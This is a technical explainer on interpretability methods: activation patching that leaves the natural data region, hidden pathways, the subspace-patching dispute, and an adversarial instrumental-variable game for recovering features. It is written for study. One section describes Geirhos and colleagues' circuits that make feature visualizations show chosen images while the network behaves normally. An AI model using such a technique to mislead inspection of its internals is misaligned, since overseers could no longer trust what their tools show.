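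A person can see at once that a face with three eyes is wrong, but cannot judge a hidden state by looking at its thousands of activations. This makes it easy to confuse three problems. A state can be unreachable or improbable (off-manifold), and it can also be unreadable, meaning that researchers have no understandable picture or description of it.

The attacked picture that produces F_adv looks ordinary, although F_adv is often improbable. A state halfway between two natural ones may be surrounded by natural states, and so appear probable by any statistical measure, although no picture produces it exactly. The state of an ordinary photograph can be unreadable if the display method works badly. Researchers have to search for an input to establish that a state is reachable, and they need a large sample of natural activations to establish that it is probable. Readability depends on human judgement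 and the display method, so it is weak evidence of reachability or probability.

### How mixing natural states leaves the natural region

Grant and colleagues, who study improbable states, call an altered state divergent if it lies outside the support of the natural states for the class the alteration is meant to produce. As the earlier disc example showed, taking one coordinate from each of two natural states can produce such a state. If the two states lie at u and v, measured from the centre of a disc of radius r, the patched state lies at (u₁, v₂), outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² exceeds r². If the natural states fill the disc evenly, about 9% of random pairs give a patched state outside it, compared with half if they all lie on the edge.

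Grant and colleagues prove a more general theorem about regions that no amount of patching can leave. A region has this property exactly when it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. If it contains every combination, patching cannot leave it, because a patch only recombines existing values. For the converse, each value in a combination occurs in some natural state, so the combination can be built by starting with a state that has the first value and patching in the others one at a time from other states. If patching cannot leave the region, every intermediate state stays in it, and so does the finished combination.

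Among regions without gaps or dents, this leaves only the axis-parallel box mentioned earlier. Real activations would form such a box only if the value of one never ruled out any value of another. Activations in a trained network usually depend on each other, so enough patching will almost certainly produce divergent states. But the theorem does not establish how far outside the region those states are, or whether the network processes them differently.

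Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods, all on language models. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations from a combination of a few learned features, and the researchers replaced the original activations with this reconstruction. Boundless distributed alignment search learns which part of the activation space carries a chosen variable, then swaps that part between two inputs. They tested the first two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

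The main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. For all three methods, the altered states were further from natural states than one natural sample was from another. Divergence is therefore common, even in methods that change the output as intended, but this does not prove that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

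A further experiment on small artificial tasks suggests that divergence can matter. Grant and colleagues trained 30 alignments, some with an added loss that keeps patched states near natural ones, and tested them on classes held out from training. Accuracy on those classes fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the earth mover's distance, which accounted for 73% of the variation. The relationship may be less general than this suggests, because the 30 runs used three different training losses, which could affect accuracy in other ways. The errors of the fitted line are also heavily skewed, so a few poor runs may have had a large influence.

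### Changes that leave the output alone

Some divergence has no effect on the output. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, then any change v with Wv = 0 disappears:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The set of such changes is the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later part of the network, ψ, and any set of states X. The behavioural null-space contains every change v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. In the cat-and-dog network, the decision depends only on which activation is larger, so adding 5 to both leaves every decision unchanged. The state (3, 1) becomes (8, 6), which may be far from any natural state, but the answer is still "cat".

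Whether this is harmless depends on what the experimenter wants to conclude. The change from (3, 1) to (8, 6) does not affect a claim about the decision, but it would invalidate a claim about how much each activation contributes. A change can also alter several intermediate layers and then cancel out by the final layer, which matters to anyone studying the intermediate layers. Sometimes a researcher makes a change in the null-space specifically to confirm that it has no effect.

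### Hidden pathways

The more serious problem arises when an altered state activates part of the network that natural states leave inactive. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway and give a small worked example. Four activations feed into three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. Mean-difference patching therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to each class-B state. The last row of the table gives the class-A average for comparison.

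| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

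Both patches change the decision to class A, but we learn nothing from the first about how the network normally recognizes that class, because it works entirely through u₃, which is zero for all four natural states. The second patch is less troubling because it works through u₁, which a natural class-A state also uses.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move each patched state to the nearest point between the two natural class-A states. The decision then returns to class B, which they take to confirm that the original effect came from divergence. The last row of the table weakens this argument, because the nearest point in both cases is the average of class A, and the network does not assign that average to class A either. A point between natural states is not necessarily natural, so the correction itself could have made the patch fail.

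Divergence can also affect behavior only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value supplied by other parts of the network. At a context value of 1, all four natural states keep their usual classes, but the first patched state moves to class C. At a value of 0.5, the same patched state gives class A, as intended, so an experimenter who tested only at 0.5 would miss the problem. Grant and colleagues recommend testing altered states in several contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null-space. They have no general method for deciding which divergence is harmful.

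### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a search for the "right" direction in activation space can lead straight to a hidden pathway. Subspace patching changes a state h only along a direction v of length 1:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Here h′ is the state from another input, and v·h measures how far h extends along v. Even if the patch makes the network behave as it would for the other input, v may not carry the relevant information.

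Makelov and colleagues' toy network turns an input x into three hidden activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), then returns 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. They call the first activation causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

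Patching the third activation for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching instead along the direction halfway between the first and second activations gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. This second patch uses variation in the disconnected first activation to switch on the dormant second one. No input can produce either patched state, because every input makes the first and third activations equal, so reachability alone does not separate the informative patch from the misleading one. They differ because the first patch uses the network's normal route to the output, while the second relies on an activation that is always zero in normal use.

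Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it should answer "Mary". They used an optimizer to search one layer's feed-forward block for a direction that carried the order of the names, and found one. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. At least three quarters of the block's dimensions have no effect on its output, so it can contain many disconnected directions.

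They compared this direction with one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference for the right name | Share of answers changed to the wrong name |
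|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward block, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction in the block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one is hardly evidence that the block had learned anything about names.

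Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They argue that natural activations vary along directions that do not affect the output, and that a faithful direction may well include some of this variation. They try to show this in the toy network using the third activation, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. When they remove its disconnected part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the test.

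This counterexample depends on scaling. After removing part of a direction, Wu and colleagues leave the remainder shorter than 1. They expect that restoring its length would make the loss larger, but here it brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output, and the test always patches along that direction. The example therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's feed-forward block has 768 outputs, so the test could distinguish between directions there.

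Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiments. The direction in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a patch can halve the preference for the right name without changing any answers. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any other pair. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the first objection by noting that several components often share a task and that three such shifts together would change the answer. They had also tested the name direction on new names and sentence templates.

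The two sides disagree about the word "illusion", but both found that the residual stream carries the order of the names and that the feed-forward block carries little or none of it. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024. That version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. Whatever the effect is called, an optimizer that searches hidden directions for a desired output can succeed through a route that the network does not normally use. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole component can reveal this.

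### How pictures of hidden features can mislead

Feature visualization seems to offer a way to inspect hidden features by eye. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the picture x to increase the activation a(x) of a chosen unit:

x ← x + α · ∇ₓ a(x)

The method finds an input that activates the unit strongly. Extra terms usually favour smoother or more natural-looking pictures. If the unit responds to feathers, the picture may be full of feather-like shapes. This input may be very different from the inputs that activate the unit in normal use.

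Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrate this with a deliberately deceptive circuit. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers, D one that responds to donuts, and E a small classifier that gives 1 for natural photographs and 0 for feature visualizations. The circuit adds three units:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is very large. For a natural photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in real photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and could make the visualizations of its units show whatever they chose. Accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

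Geirhos and colleagues' second method works without a separate classifier. Visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so the method adds units whose thresholds are too high for natural pictures to reach. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units almost identical without changing accuracy. The added units are hidden pathways in Grant and colleagues' sense, and here changing the picture is enough to activate them.

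Few people will tamper with a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They visualized units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class, then fed the images back through the network and compared the activations at every layer with those of real photographs. A score of 1 means that a visualization of a class is as similar to real photographs of that class as those photographs are to each other, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar than photographs of a different class. The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

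A visualization of a cat unit may thus reach the "cat" output along a largely different path from a photograph of a cat. This is strong evidence against using such pictures to explain how the network processes photographs, at least for Inception-V1 and this way of making them. Adversarially trained networks may do better, since their gradients produce more recognizable pictures. But these networks could still process recognizable pictures along an unusual path, and the test on Inception-V1 does not show whether they do.

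Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the problem has no general solution for methods that only search for extreme activations. Two units can have the same most activating picture and the same least activating picture, while one is almost fully active for every picture in between and the other is almost inactive. Someone who knows only the two extremes can do no better than guess that a unit's response to another picture is halfway between them. The theorem holds even if the units belong to a trained neural network or if their responses are piecewise linear. Visualizations may still be useful in particular cases, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations alongside real examples from the dataset to suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

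To display a whole altered state instead of a single unit, researchers look for a picture whose activations come as close as possible to that state. Every picture produces a reachable state, so if the target is unreachable, the picture must show something else. In the two-unit ReLU example, the closest that any input comes to the impossible state (0.95, 0.1) is (0.95, 0), and the resulting input doesn't show that 0.1 is missing. The same caution applies to the hen and langur pictures of Kim and colleagues. A clear picture can't establish that an altered state is natural unless someone also feeds it back through the network and compares its activations with the target state.

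## A worst-case feature game built on natural features

Kim and colleagues create their altered states by training two small networks against each other. The test function g learns changes to the hidden features that spoil the prediction, and the hypothesis model h learns changes that restore it. The game is based on instrumental-variable regression, which economists use to separate causes from correlations, but only part of the economic argument applies to hidden features.

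### Instrumental variables

Card's study, described earlier, used distance to the nearest college as an instrument to estimate how much schooling adds to earnings. Ability and other hidden influences on both schooling and earnings are confounders.

In an invented example, half of the people in a survey grew up near a college. They average 14 years of schooling and earn £32,000 on average, while the other half average 13 years and £30,000. If the instrument is valid, the extra year of schooling accounts for the whole £2,000 difference in earnings. A direct comparison of people with more and less schooling might have given £3,500 per year of schooling, because it includes the effect of ability.

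A valid instrument must meet three conditions. It must affect the treatment, here schooling (relevance). It must affect the outcome only through the treatment (the exclusion restriction), so living near a college must not raise earnings in some other way, such as through better local jobs. It must also be unrelated to the confounders (unconfoundedness), which would fail if ambitious parents tended to move close to colleges.

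Researchers can confirm relevance from the data, but the other two conditions depend largely on knowledge of the subject. Microsoft Research's *Adversarial machine learning and instrumental variables for flexible causal modeling* gives an example where those two conditions are easier to believe. The weather in Brazil affects the price of coffee in the United States, but has no direct effect on American demand for coffee. An economist can therefore use the weather to estimate how demand responds to price.

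### From average errors to a game

Let Z be the instrument, T the treatment and Y the outcome. The economist wants a function h that gives the causal effect of T on Y, and requires that

E[ Y − h(T) | Z ] = 0 for every value of Z

This is a conditional moment restriction. "Moment" means an average, and "conditional" means averaging separately for each value of the instrument. Under this restriction, h can be wrong about individuals, as long as the instrument does not predict the errors.

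In the survey, with earnings in thousands of pounds, h(T) = 4 + 2T predicts 32 for the average person near a college and 30 for the average person far from one. Both predictions match the data, so h satisfies the restriction. The steeper line h(T) = −16.25 + 3.5T is also right on average over the whole survey, but it predicts 32.75 for the near group, which is 0.75 too high, and 29.25 for the far group, which is 0.75 too low. Because distance predicts its error, this line violates the restriction.

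Distance can take any value, so a real study has infinitely many such conditions to meet. The generalized method of moments, for which the economist Lars Hansen won a Nobel Prize, replaces them with averages over the whole dataset:

E[ (Y − h(T)) · w(Z) ] = 0

Here w is a test function, which gives each person a weight that depends only on the instrument. Setting w to 1 for people near a college and 0 for everyone else checks the near group. With limited data we can't check every w, and it is hard to know which to choose.

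Lewis and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments*, let an adversary choose. The modeller picks h to make the violation small, and the adversary picks w to make it large:

min over h of max over w of ( E[ (Y − h(T)) · w(Z) ] )²

If some h satisfies the original restriction, the solutions of this problem are exactly the functions that satisfy it. For the steep line, the w that selects the near group gives an average of −0.375, because half of the people have an error of −0.75 and the other half have a weight of zero. The square of that average is about 0.14. For 4 + 2T, the result is zero whichever w the adversary chooses.

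The square is essential because the weights of Lewis and Syrgkanis are never negative. Without it, the modeller could make the average as low as desired by predicting absurdly high earnings. Raising every prediction by a million pounds would change the average from −0.375 to about −500, which would be a much better score if lower were always better.

In later work with Dikkala and Mackey, they dropped the square and added a penalty that, as Microsoft Research explains, discourages tests with high variance. A simple version subtracts the average of w(Z)² from the adversary's score. If m is the average error at some value of Z, the adversary maximizes m·w − w² at that value. The best choice is w = m/2, so the adversary must be allowed to choose negative weights to match the sign of m. The resulting score, m²/4, is never negative and is zero only when m is zero, so the modeller has the same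 target as with the square.

Lewis and Syrgkanis solve the game in many small rounds. In each round, the modeller adjusts h to reduce the current violation, while the adversary shifts weight towards the tests that h fails by most. They prove that the average of these rounds approaches a solution when the loss is convex in the parameters of h. The loss is not convex for neural networks, but training them this way often works. In simulations, the method did better than several leading alternatives, including one that also uses neural networks.

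Passing the test means less when the instrument is weak. If distance had no effect on schooling, a function that ignored schooling and predicted average earnings for everyone would pass, because its errors would also be unrelated to distance. The guarantee of Lewis and Syrgkanis therefore weakens with the link between Z and T.

### Applying the method inside a network

Kim and colleagues want to know which part of the adversarial features still supports the correct prediction. They assume that unknown confounders influence both the adversarial features and the outcome, just as ability influences both schooling and earnings. They also assume that an instrument can remove this influence. The table shows how the parts of the two problems correspond.

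| Role | College example | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument Z | Distance to the nearest college | Feature variation, F_adv − F_natural |
| Treatment T | Years of schooling | Adversarial features, F_adv |
| Outcome Y | Earnings | Causal features |
| Confounders | Ability, family background | Unknown |
| Model h | Predicts earnings from schooling | Recovers features that support the correct class |
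| Test function | Weights people by distance | Produces a worst-case change from Z |

The correspondence is loose in two places. First, feature variation, Z, is part of the treatment by definition, since F_adv = F_natural + Z, whereas distance to a college is not part of a person's schooling. Second, Kim and colleagues argue, and partly test, that Z meets the three conditions for an instrument, but Z results from an attack on this particular network, using this particular picture and usually its true label, so it does not come from outside the system as the weather in Brazil does.

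The test function has also changed its job. For Lewis and Syrgkanis, w only decides which errors count most, and the adversary can't change anyone's schooling. For Kim and colleagues, g(Z) is also the treatment that h receives. Their first version of the game is

min over h of max over g of E[ (Y − h(g(Z))) · g(Z) ]

The adversary now chooses both the weights and the data. This turns a statistical check on a model into something much closer to adversarial training.

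Kim and colleagues explain the change partly by the number of activations. A single layer's features have thousands of dimensions, while a treatment such as years of schooling has one. They say conventional methods based on the conditional moment restriction do badly when the treatment has many dimensions, because the estimation problem becomes ill-posed. Roughly, this means that very different functions can satisfy the restriction almost equally well, so small errors in the data can change the answer greatly.

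### Why the natural features stay in the formula

The simplest way to make a counterfactual treatment would be to apply the test function directly to the adversarial features, giving g(F_adv). Kim and colleagues reject this because g could replace the features with values that the earlier layers could never produce. A feature recovered from such values would exist only as a manipulation of one layer, which is what they mean by an "imaginary feature".

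They use the natural features as a fixed base instead, in three steps:

1. Apply the test function to Z. The counterfactual treatment is F_natural + g(Z).

2. Subtract F_natural again and give the remaining change, g(Z), to the hypothesis model.

3. Add F_natural to the output. The recovered feature is F_natural + h(g(Z)).

So g and h both deal only in changes, and neither receives the natural features directly.

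In the cat-and-dog network used earlier, F_natural = (3, 1), F_adv = (2, 3) and Z = (−1, 2). If g doubles its input, the counterfactual is (3, 1) + (−2, 4) = (1, 5), which the network classifies as "dog" by a wide margin. If h responds to (−2, 4) with the change (1, −0.5), the recovered feature is (4, 0.5), and the answer is "cat" again.

The formula does not by itself guarantee that a real picture could produce the counterfactual. If g returned (−5, 0), the counterfactual would be (−2, 1), which is unreachable at a layer that sets negative values to zero. Any state S can be written as F_natural + (S − F_natural), so adding the natural features sets the starting point of the change without limiting its size.

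The formula does give a weaker guarantee, which is that it preserves the difference between the natural features of two pictures with the same Z. Suppose those features are (3, 1) and (6, 2). Because g receives only Z, it must add the same change to both, so the resulting states still differ by (3, 1). With g(F_adv), the test function could map both pictures to a single state and erase the difference. The natural-plus-change formula rules this out as long as Z does not identify the picture. In practice Z may carry a lot of information about the picture, because attacks on different pictures cause different patterns of activations.

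Adding F_natural also makes h's task much easier. If h returned zero for every input, the recovered feature would be F_natural, and the network would give the same answer as for the clean picture. Without F_natural, h would have to use the feature variation alone to build a state that the network recognizes. A correct answer from F_natural + h(g(Z)) is therefore weak evidence that h extracts anything useful from Z, since F_natural alone was usually enough to produce that answer.

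Kim and colleagues partly concede the first problem. They acknowledge that h may produce states that the network cannot generate. Before using these states for training, they search for a picture with nearly the same prediction, a step called causal inversion. The natural-plus-change formula is therefore best seen as a sensible starting point that still needs a separate check on reachability.

### From hidden features to probabilities

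The game needs an outcome Y to compare with the output of h. In the college example, Y is what people earn, which the survey records. But nobody has a dataset of correct causal features, which Kim and colleagues call the main obstacle to using the economic version directly. They compare class predictions instead of features. In their slides, Y is the label "frog", the test function produces a state that the network classifies as "car", and the hypothesis model has to recover "frog".

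Let p_g be the probability that the rest of the network, f_l+, assigns to the true class at the counterfactual F_natural + g(Z), and let p_h be the probability it assigns to the true class at the recovered feature F_natural + h(g(Z)). The network stays fixed while g and h train, so these probabilities change only when g or h changes.

The method uses the logarithms of these probabilities. Logarithms turn an entire layer of activations into a single number, and they are also the basis of the usual loss for training classifiers. A perfect prediction has probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the error that replaces Y − h(T) is

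log 1 − log p_h = −log p_h

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss at the recovered feature. It is 0 when the network assigns probability 1 to the true class and increases without limit as p_h approaches 0.

The logarithm at the counterfactual, log p_g, takes the place of the test function's weight. Ignoring signs for now, the game becomes

min over h of max over g of E[ (−log p_h) · (−log p_g) ]

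Both factors are now zero or positive. The hypothesis model reduces their product by raising p_h, and the test function increases the product by lowering p_g, by making a change that h cannot repair, or both.

### The game with numbers

Suppose the true class of one picture has a probability of 0.8 after h and 0.1 after g. With natural logarithms, the two factors are 0.223 and 2.303, and their product is 0.51. The next two rows show one move by each player. The final column gives the value with the signs that Kim and colleagues print, which the next part explains.

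| Position | p_h | p_g | −log p_h | −log p_g | Product | With the printed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.223 | 2.303 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| After g makes the state worse | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.223 | 4.605 | 1.03 | −1.03 |
| After h improves the recovery | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.051 | 4.605 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

Lowering p_g from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the product. Raising p_h from 0.8 to 0.95 then reduces it by more than three quarters. The moves are less independent in real training, where h takes the output of g as its input, so changing g usually changes p_h too.

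This link between the two networks affects which counterfactuals score highest in the game. Suppose g makes a different change that gives p_g = 0.3 and p_h = 0.4. The network now gives the true class three times the probability it had at the start, yet the product is 1.204 × 0.916 = 1.10, higher than in any row of the table. The best move for g can therefore be a change that does less damage but is harder to undo. Kim and colleagues call the result a worst-case counterfactual, which is accurate if "worst" means worst for this particular h. The network may be less likely to give the right answer in some other state.

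For a fixed g, training h amounts to minimizing cross-entropy with a weight on each picture. A picture with p_g = 0.01 has a weight of 4.605, while one with p_g = 0.9 has a weight of 0.105. The first counts about 44 times as much, so h learns mainly from pictures where g has done serious damage. If g leaves a picture at p_g = 1, its weight is zero and it does not affect h's training.

g's possible gain also has no upper limit. The second factor is 4.6 at p_g = 0.01 and 13.8 at p_g = 0.000001. Unless h makes the recovery perfect, g can always raise the product by making the true class less likely.

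### The signs in the published formula

The formula as Kim and colleagues print it uses log p_g without a minus sign:

min over h of max over g of E[ (log 1 − log p_h) · log p_g ]

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the first factor is zero or positive and the second is zero or negative. Their product is therefore never positive. The last column of the table lists the product's values.

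As written, the formula rewards both networks for the opposite of what they are meant to do. g is supposed to maximize the value, but lowering p_g from 0.1 to 0.01 drops it from −0.51 to −1.03. h is supposed to minimize the value, but raising p_h from 0.8 to 0.95 increases it from −1.03 to −0.24. Training on this formula would therefore teach h to destroy the correct prediction and g to preserve it.

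The intended direction is still clear. Kim and colleagues' slides describe g as interfering with the search for causal features and h as satisfying the moment restriction despite that interference. The slides also state that the min-max game assumes the moment is "semi-positive", meaning never negative. Replacing log p_g with its magnitude satisfies this assumption and gives both networks the right objectives.

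*TRACE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the method, describes the same aims. It adapts the method to object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture, and to attacks that paste a conspicuous patch into the scene. It keeps the definition of Z and the roles of g and h. Its score multiplies the detector's confidence that an object is present by the probability of the object's class. The test function minimizes this score and the hypothesis model maximizes it.

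Assuming a non-negative moment is not enough for every version of the formula. The slides abbreviate the final objective by writing the network's output where the logarithms should be. If that output meant the plain probability of the true class, the starting position would give (1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02, and lowering p_g to 0.01 would reduce this to 0.002, so g would again lower its own score by doing what it is meant to do. The magnitudes of the logarithms avoid this problem because they increase as the probability falls.

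Economists avoid this problem in two ways. Lewis and Syrgkanis square the average, which removes its sign. In the version with a penalty, the adversary can choose positive or negative weights, so it can always match the sign of the error. Neither applies here, because the printed formula does not square the average and log p_g can have only one sign. The mistake is probably one of notation, and a single minus sign corrects it, but anyone who programs the method directly from the formula would train both networks in the wrong direction.

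### How much of the causal argument remains

With the signs corrected, the game is a reasonable way to train a network that repairs damaged features, but it may not still remove confounding.

In the economic version, positive and negative errors can cancel. If one person near a college earns £5,000 more than h predicts and another earns £5,000 less, their average error is zero. This lets the economist ignore ability, because able and less able people live at every distance if the instrument is valid. The restriction can hold exactly even if h predicts individual earnings badly.

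In the feature version, −log p_h is never negative, so the products can't cancel out, and their average can reach zero only if, for every picture, either p_h or p_g equals 1. The original condition required errors that the instrument could not predict, whereas this one requires no errors at all, except on pictures that g failed to damage. The new condition therefore requires accuracy, which a method can achieve just as well by exploiting a confounder as by removing one.

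Averaging also requires groups of data points that share a value of the instrument. Microsoft Research describes the causal model as one fitted to the average of each such group. When the instrument is distance, many people have about the same value. Feature variation has thousands of dimensions, so two pictures will hardly ever have nearly the same Z. If every picture forms its own group, averaging leaves the data unchanged. A small network such as g will give similar outputs for somewhat similar values of Z, which may restore some averaging, but Kim and colleagues do not prove that this is enough to remove a confounder.

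The theorems about the economic game therefore do not establish that F_natural + h(g(Z)) is causal in the economist's sense. Kim and colleagues say they make their estimates in an unbiased setting, free of unknown confounders. That would follow if Z were a valid instrument and the usual moment restriction held, but the final objective enforces a different condition. It is safer to treat "causal feature" as a name for whatever h recovers and to judge its usefulness by experiment.

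### The penalty on the test function

If the test functions in this kind of game are too simple, the adversary misses real errors. Microsoft Research says a rich enough set of test functions must contain the difference between any two candidate models, averaged at each value of the instrument. But if the set is too flexible, the adversary picks up accidents of the particular dataset. Statisticians measure this flexibility with Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the functions in a set can match randomly assigned labels of +1 and −1, since a set that can match any random labels can find a pattern in any data.

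Kim and colleagues use a localized version of this idea, which considers only part of the set of functions, to justify a penalty on g. With magnitudes in place of the printed signs, the final objective is

min over h of max over g of E[ (−log p_h) · (−log p_g) ] − | E[ Z − g(Z) ] |²

The penalty is the squared length of the average difference between the original feature variation and the output of g. It lowers the maximizing player's score, which encourages g to keep this difference small. Kim and colleagues worry that if the counterfactuals stray too far from what the network can produce, h can reach only a narrow range of states and will be biased toward a few classes.

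If every picture had Z = (−1, 2) and g doubled it to (−2, 4), the average difference would be (1, −2) and the penalty would be 1² + 2² = 5. That is large compared with the products in the table, so doubling would rarely improve g's objective.

But the penalty takes the average before squaring, so opposite changes can cancel. Suppose two pictures have Z = (−1, 2) and Z = (1, −2), and g multiplies both by 100. The average of Z is (0, 0), and so is the average of g(Z). The penalty is therefore zero, although the first picture's counterfactual is now (3, 1) + (−100, 200) = (−97, 201). Squaring each picture's difference before averaging would have given a penalty of 49,005. The published version discourages a consistent drift across the dataset but doesn't limit any single state.

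The penalty is zero when g(Z) = Z, and the counterfactual is then F_natural + Z, which is F_adv. The penalty therefore doesn't pull the counterfactual towards the natural features. The method adds a change to the natural features and uses the adversarial features as the reference for how large that change should be on average. This is sensible if the aim is to stay near reachable states, because the attacked picture produces F_adv, but it would be a poor choice for staying near ordinary photographs, since F_adv is often improbable.

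### The four combinations

After training, Kim and colleagues feed four different states into the rest of the network and compare its predictions. All four begin with the natural features. The table continues the cat-and-dog example, where g still doubles its input and the outputs for h are invented.

| Name | Definition | Change added to (3, 1) | State | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial feature (Adv) | F_natural + Z | (−1, 2) | (2, 3) | Dog |
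| Counterfactual feature (CF) | F_natural + g(Z) | (−2, 4) | (1, 5) | Dog |
| Counterfactual causal feature (CC) | F_natural + h(g(Z)) | (1, −0.5) | (4, 0.5) | Cat |
| Adversarial causal feature (AC) | F_natural + h(Z) | (0.5, −0.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | Cat |

Adv, the baseline, is the state that the attacked picture produces. CF is that state after g has made it worse, and CC shows how well h can repair g's damage. Lee and colleagues define CF and CC the same way for object detectors, using the features of the scene before the patch as the base.

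AC leaves out the test function and applies h directly to Z, the feature variation from the attack. Kim and colleagues later use this combination to train more robust classifiers. Because h is trained only on g(Z), applying it to Z is a slightly different task. If g makes the damage worse in roughly the same direction, Z should be an easier case of the same problem. But h could succeed on g(Z) and still fail on Z if g produces an unrelated kind of change.

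Computing any of the last three states requires both the clean picture and its attacked version, because Z is the difference between their features. A deployed classifier receives only one picture, with no indication of whether someone has altered it. The combinations can therefore help researchers study a network, but they cannot directly protect one in use.

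## What the evidence shows about preserving natural features

Kim and colleagues passed the four combinations of features through the rest of each network, and the accuracies were in the order the game predicts. This is only weak evidence for keeping the natural features in the formula, because the paper's main text reports no run without them. The attack that produces Z also normally uses the true label, so part of the accuracy may simply come from h recovering the label from Z.

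### Accuracy of the four combinations

Kim and colleagues took features from the last convolutional layer of two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They produced Z with three attacks, PGD, FGSM and CW∞. FGSM takes a single large step in the direction that increases the loss, and CW∞ compares class scores instead of using cross-entropy.

The counterfactual feature (CF) was the least accurate, followed by the adversarial feature (Adv). The two features recovered by h, CC and AC, were far more accurate than Adv, and their accuracy was roughly constant across the attacks. AC, which applies h directly to Z, was more accurate than CC, which applies h to the output of g.

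CF's last place confirms that g learned what it was trained to do. Kim and colleagues call it an "obvious result". Adv is too easy a baseline for judging the success of CC and AC, because an h that always returned zero would match the network's ordinary clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained VGG-16 has a clean accuracy of 78.5% and an accuracy under PGD of 44.8%. For ResNet-18, these are 82.0% and 46.5%. An h that returned zero would therefore beat Adv by more than 30 points on both networks.

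Setting h to zero would also give the same accuracy under every attack, since F_natural comes from the clean picture. VGG-16's accuracy falls from 49.8% under FGSM to 42.6% under CW∞, but F_natural + 0 would score 78.5% under both. Kim and colleagues interpret the stability of CC and AC as an ability to overcome many kinds of perturbation, but F_natural alone could produce most of that stability.

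A better test would compare CC and AC with F_natural. The average treatment effect is normally the difference between the average outcomes with and without a treatment, but Kim and colleagues use accuracy in its place. If AC scored a hypothetical 85% on VGG-16, it would be 40 points above Adv but only 6.5 points above F_natural, and those 6.5 points would be h's contribution.

### The hen and langur pictures

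Kim and colleagues also used feature visualization to make pictures from the natural features, Adv, CF and AC. The pictures from the natural features and AC showed the correct object. Those from Adv looked more like the class that the attack had produced, and those from CF looked even more like it. In one ImageNet example, a worm fence (a zigzag wooden fence) became a hen, with red flowers turning into a red comb and patches of feathers. In another, a photograph labelled "croquet ball" became a langur, a kind of monkey, and the people in it took on the langur's features.

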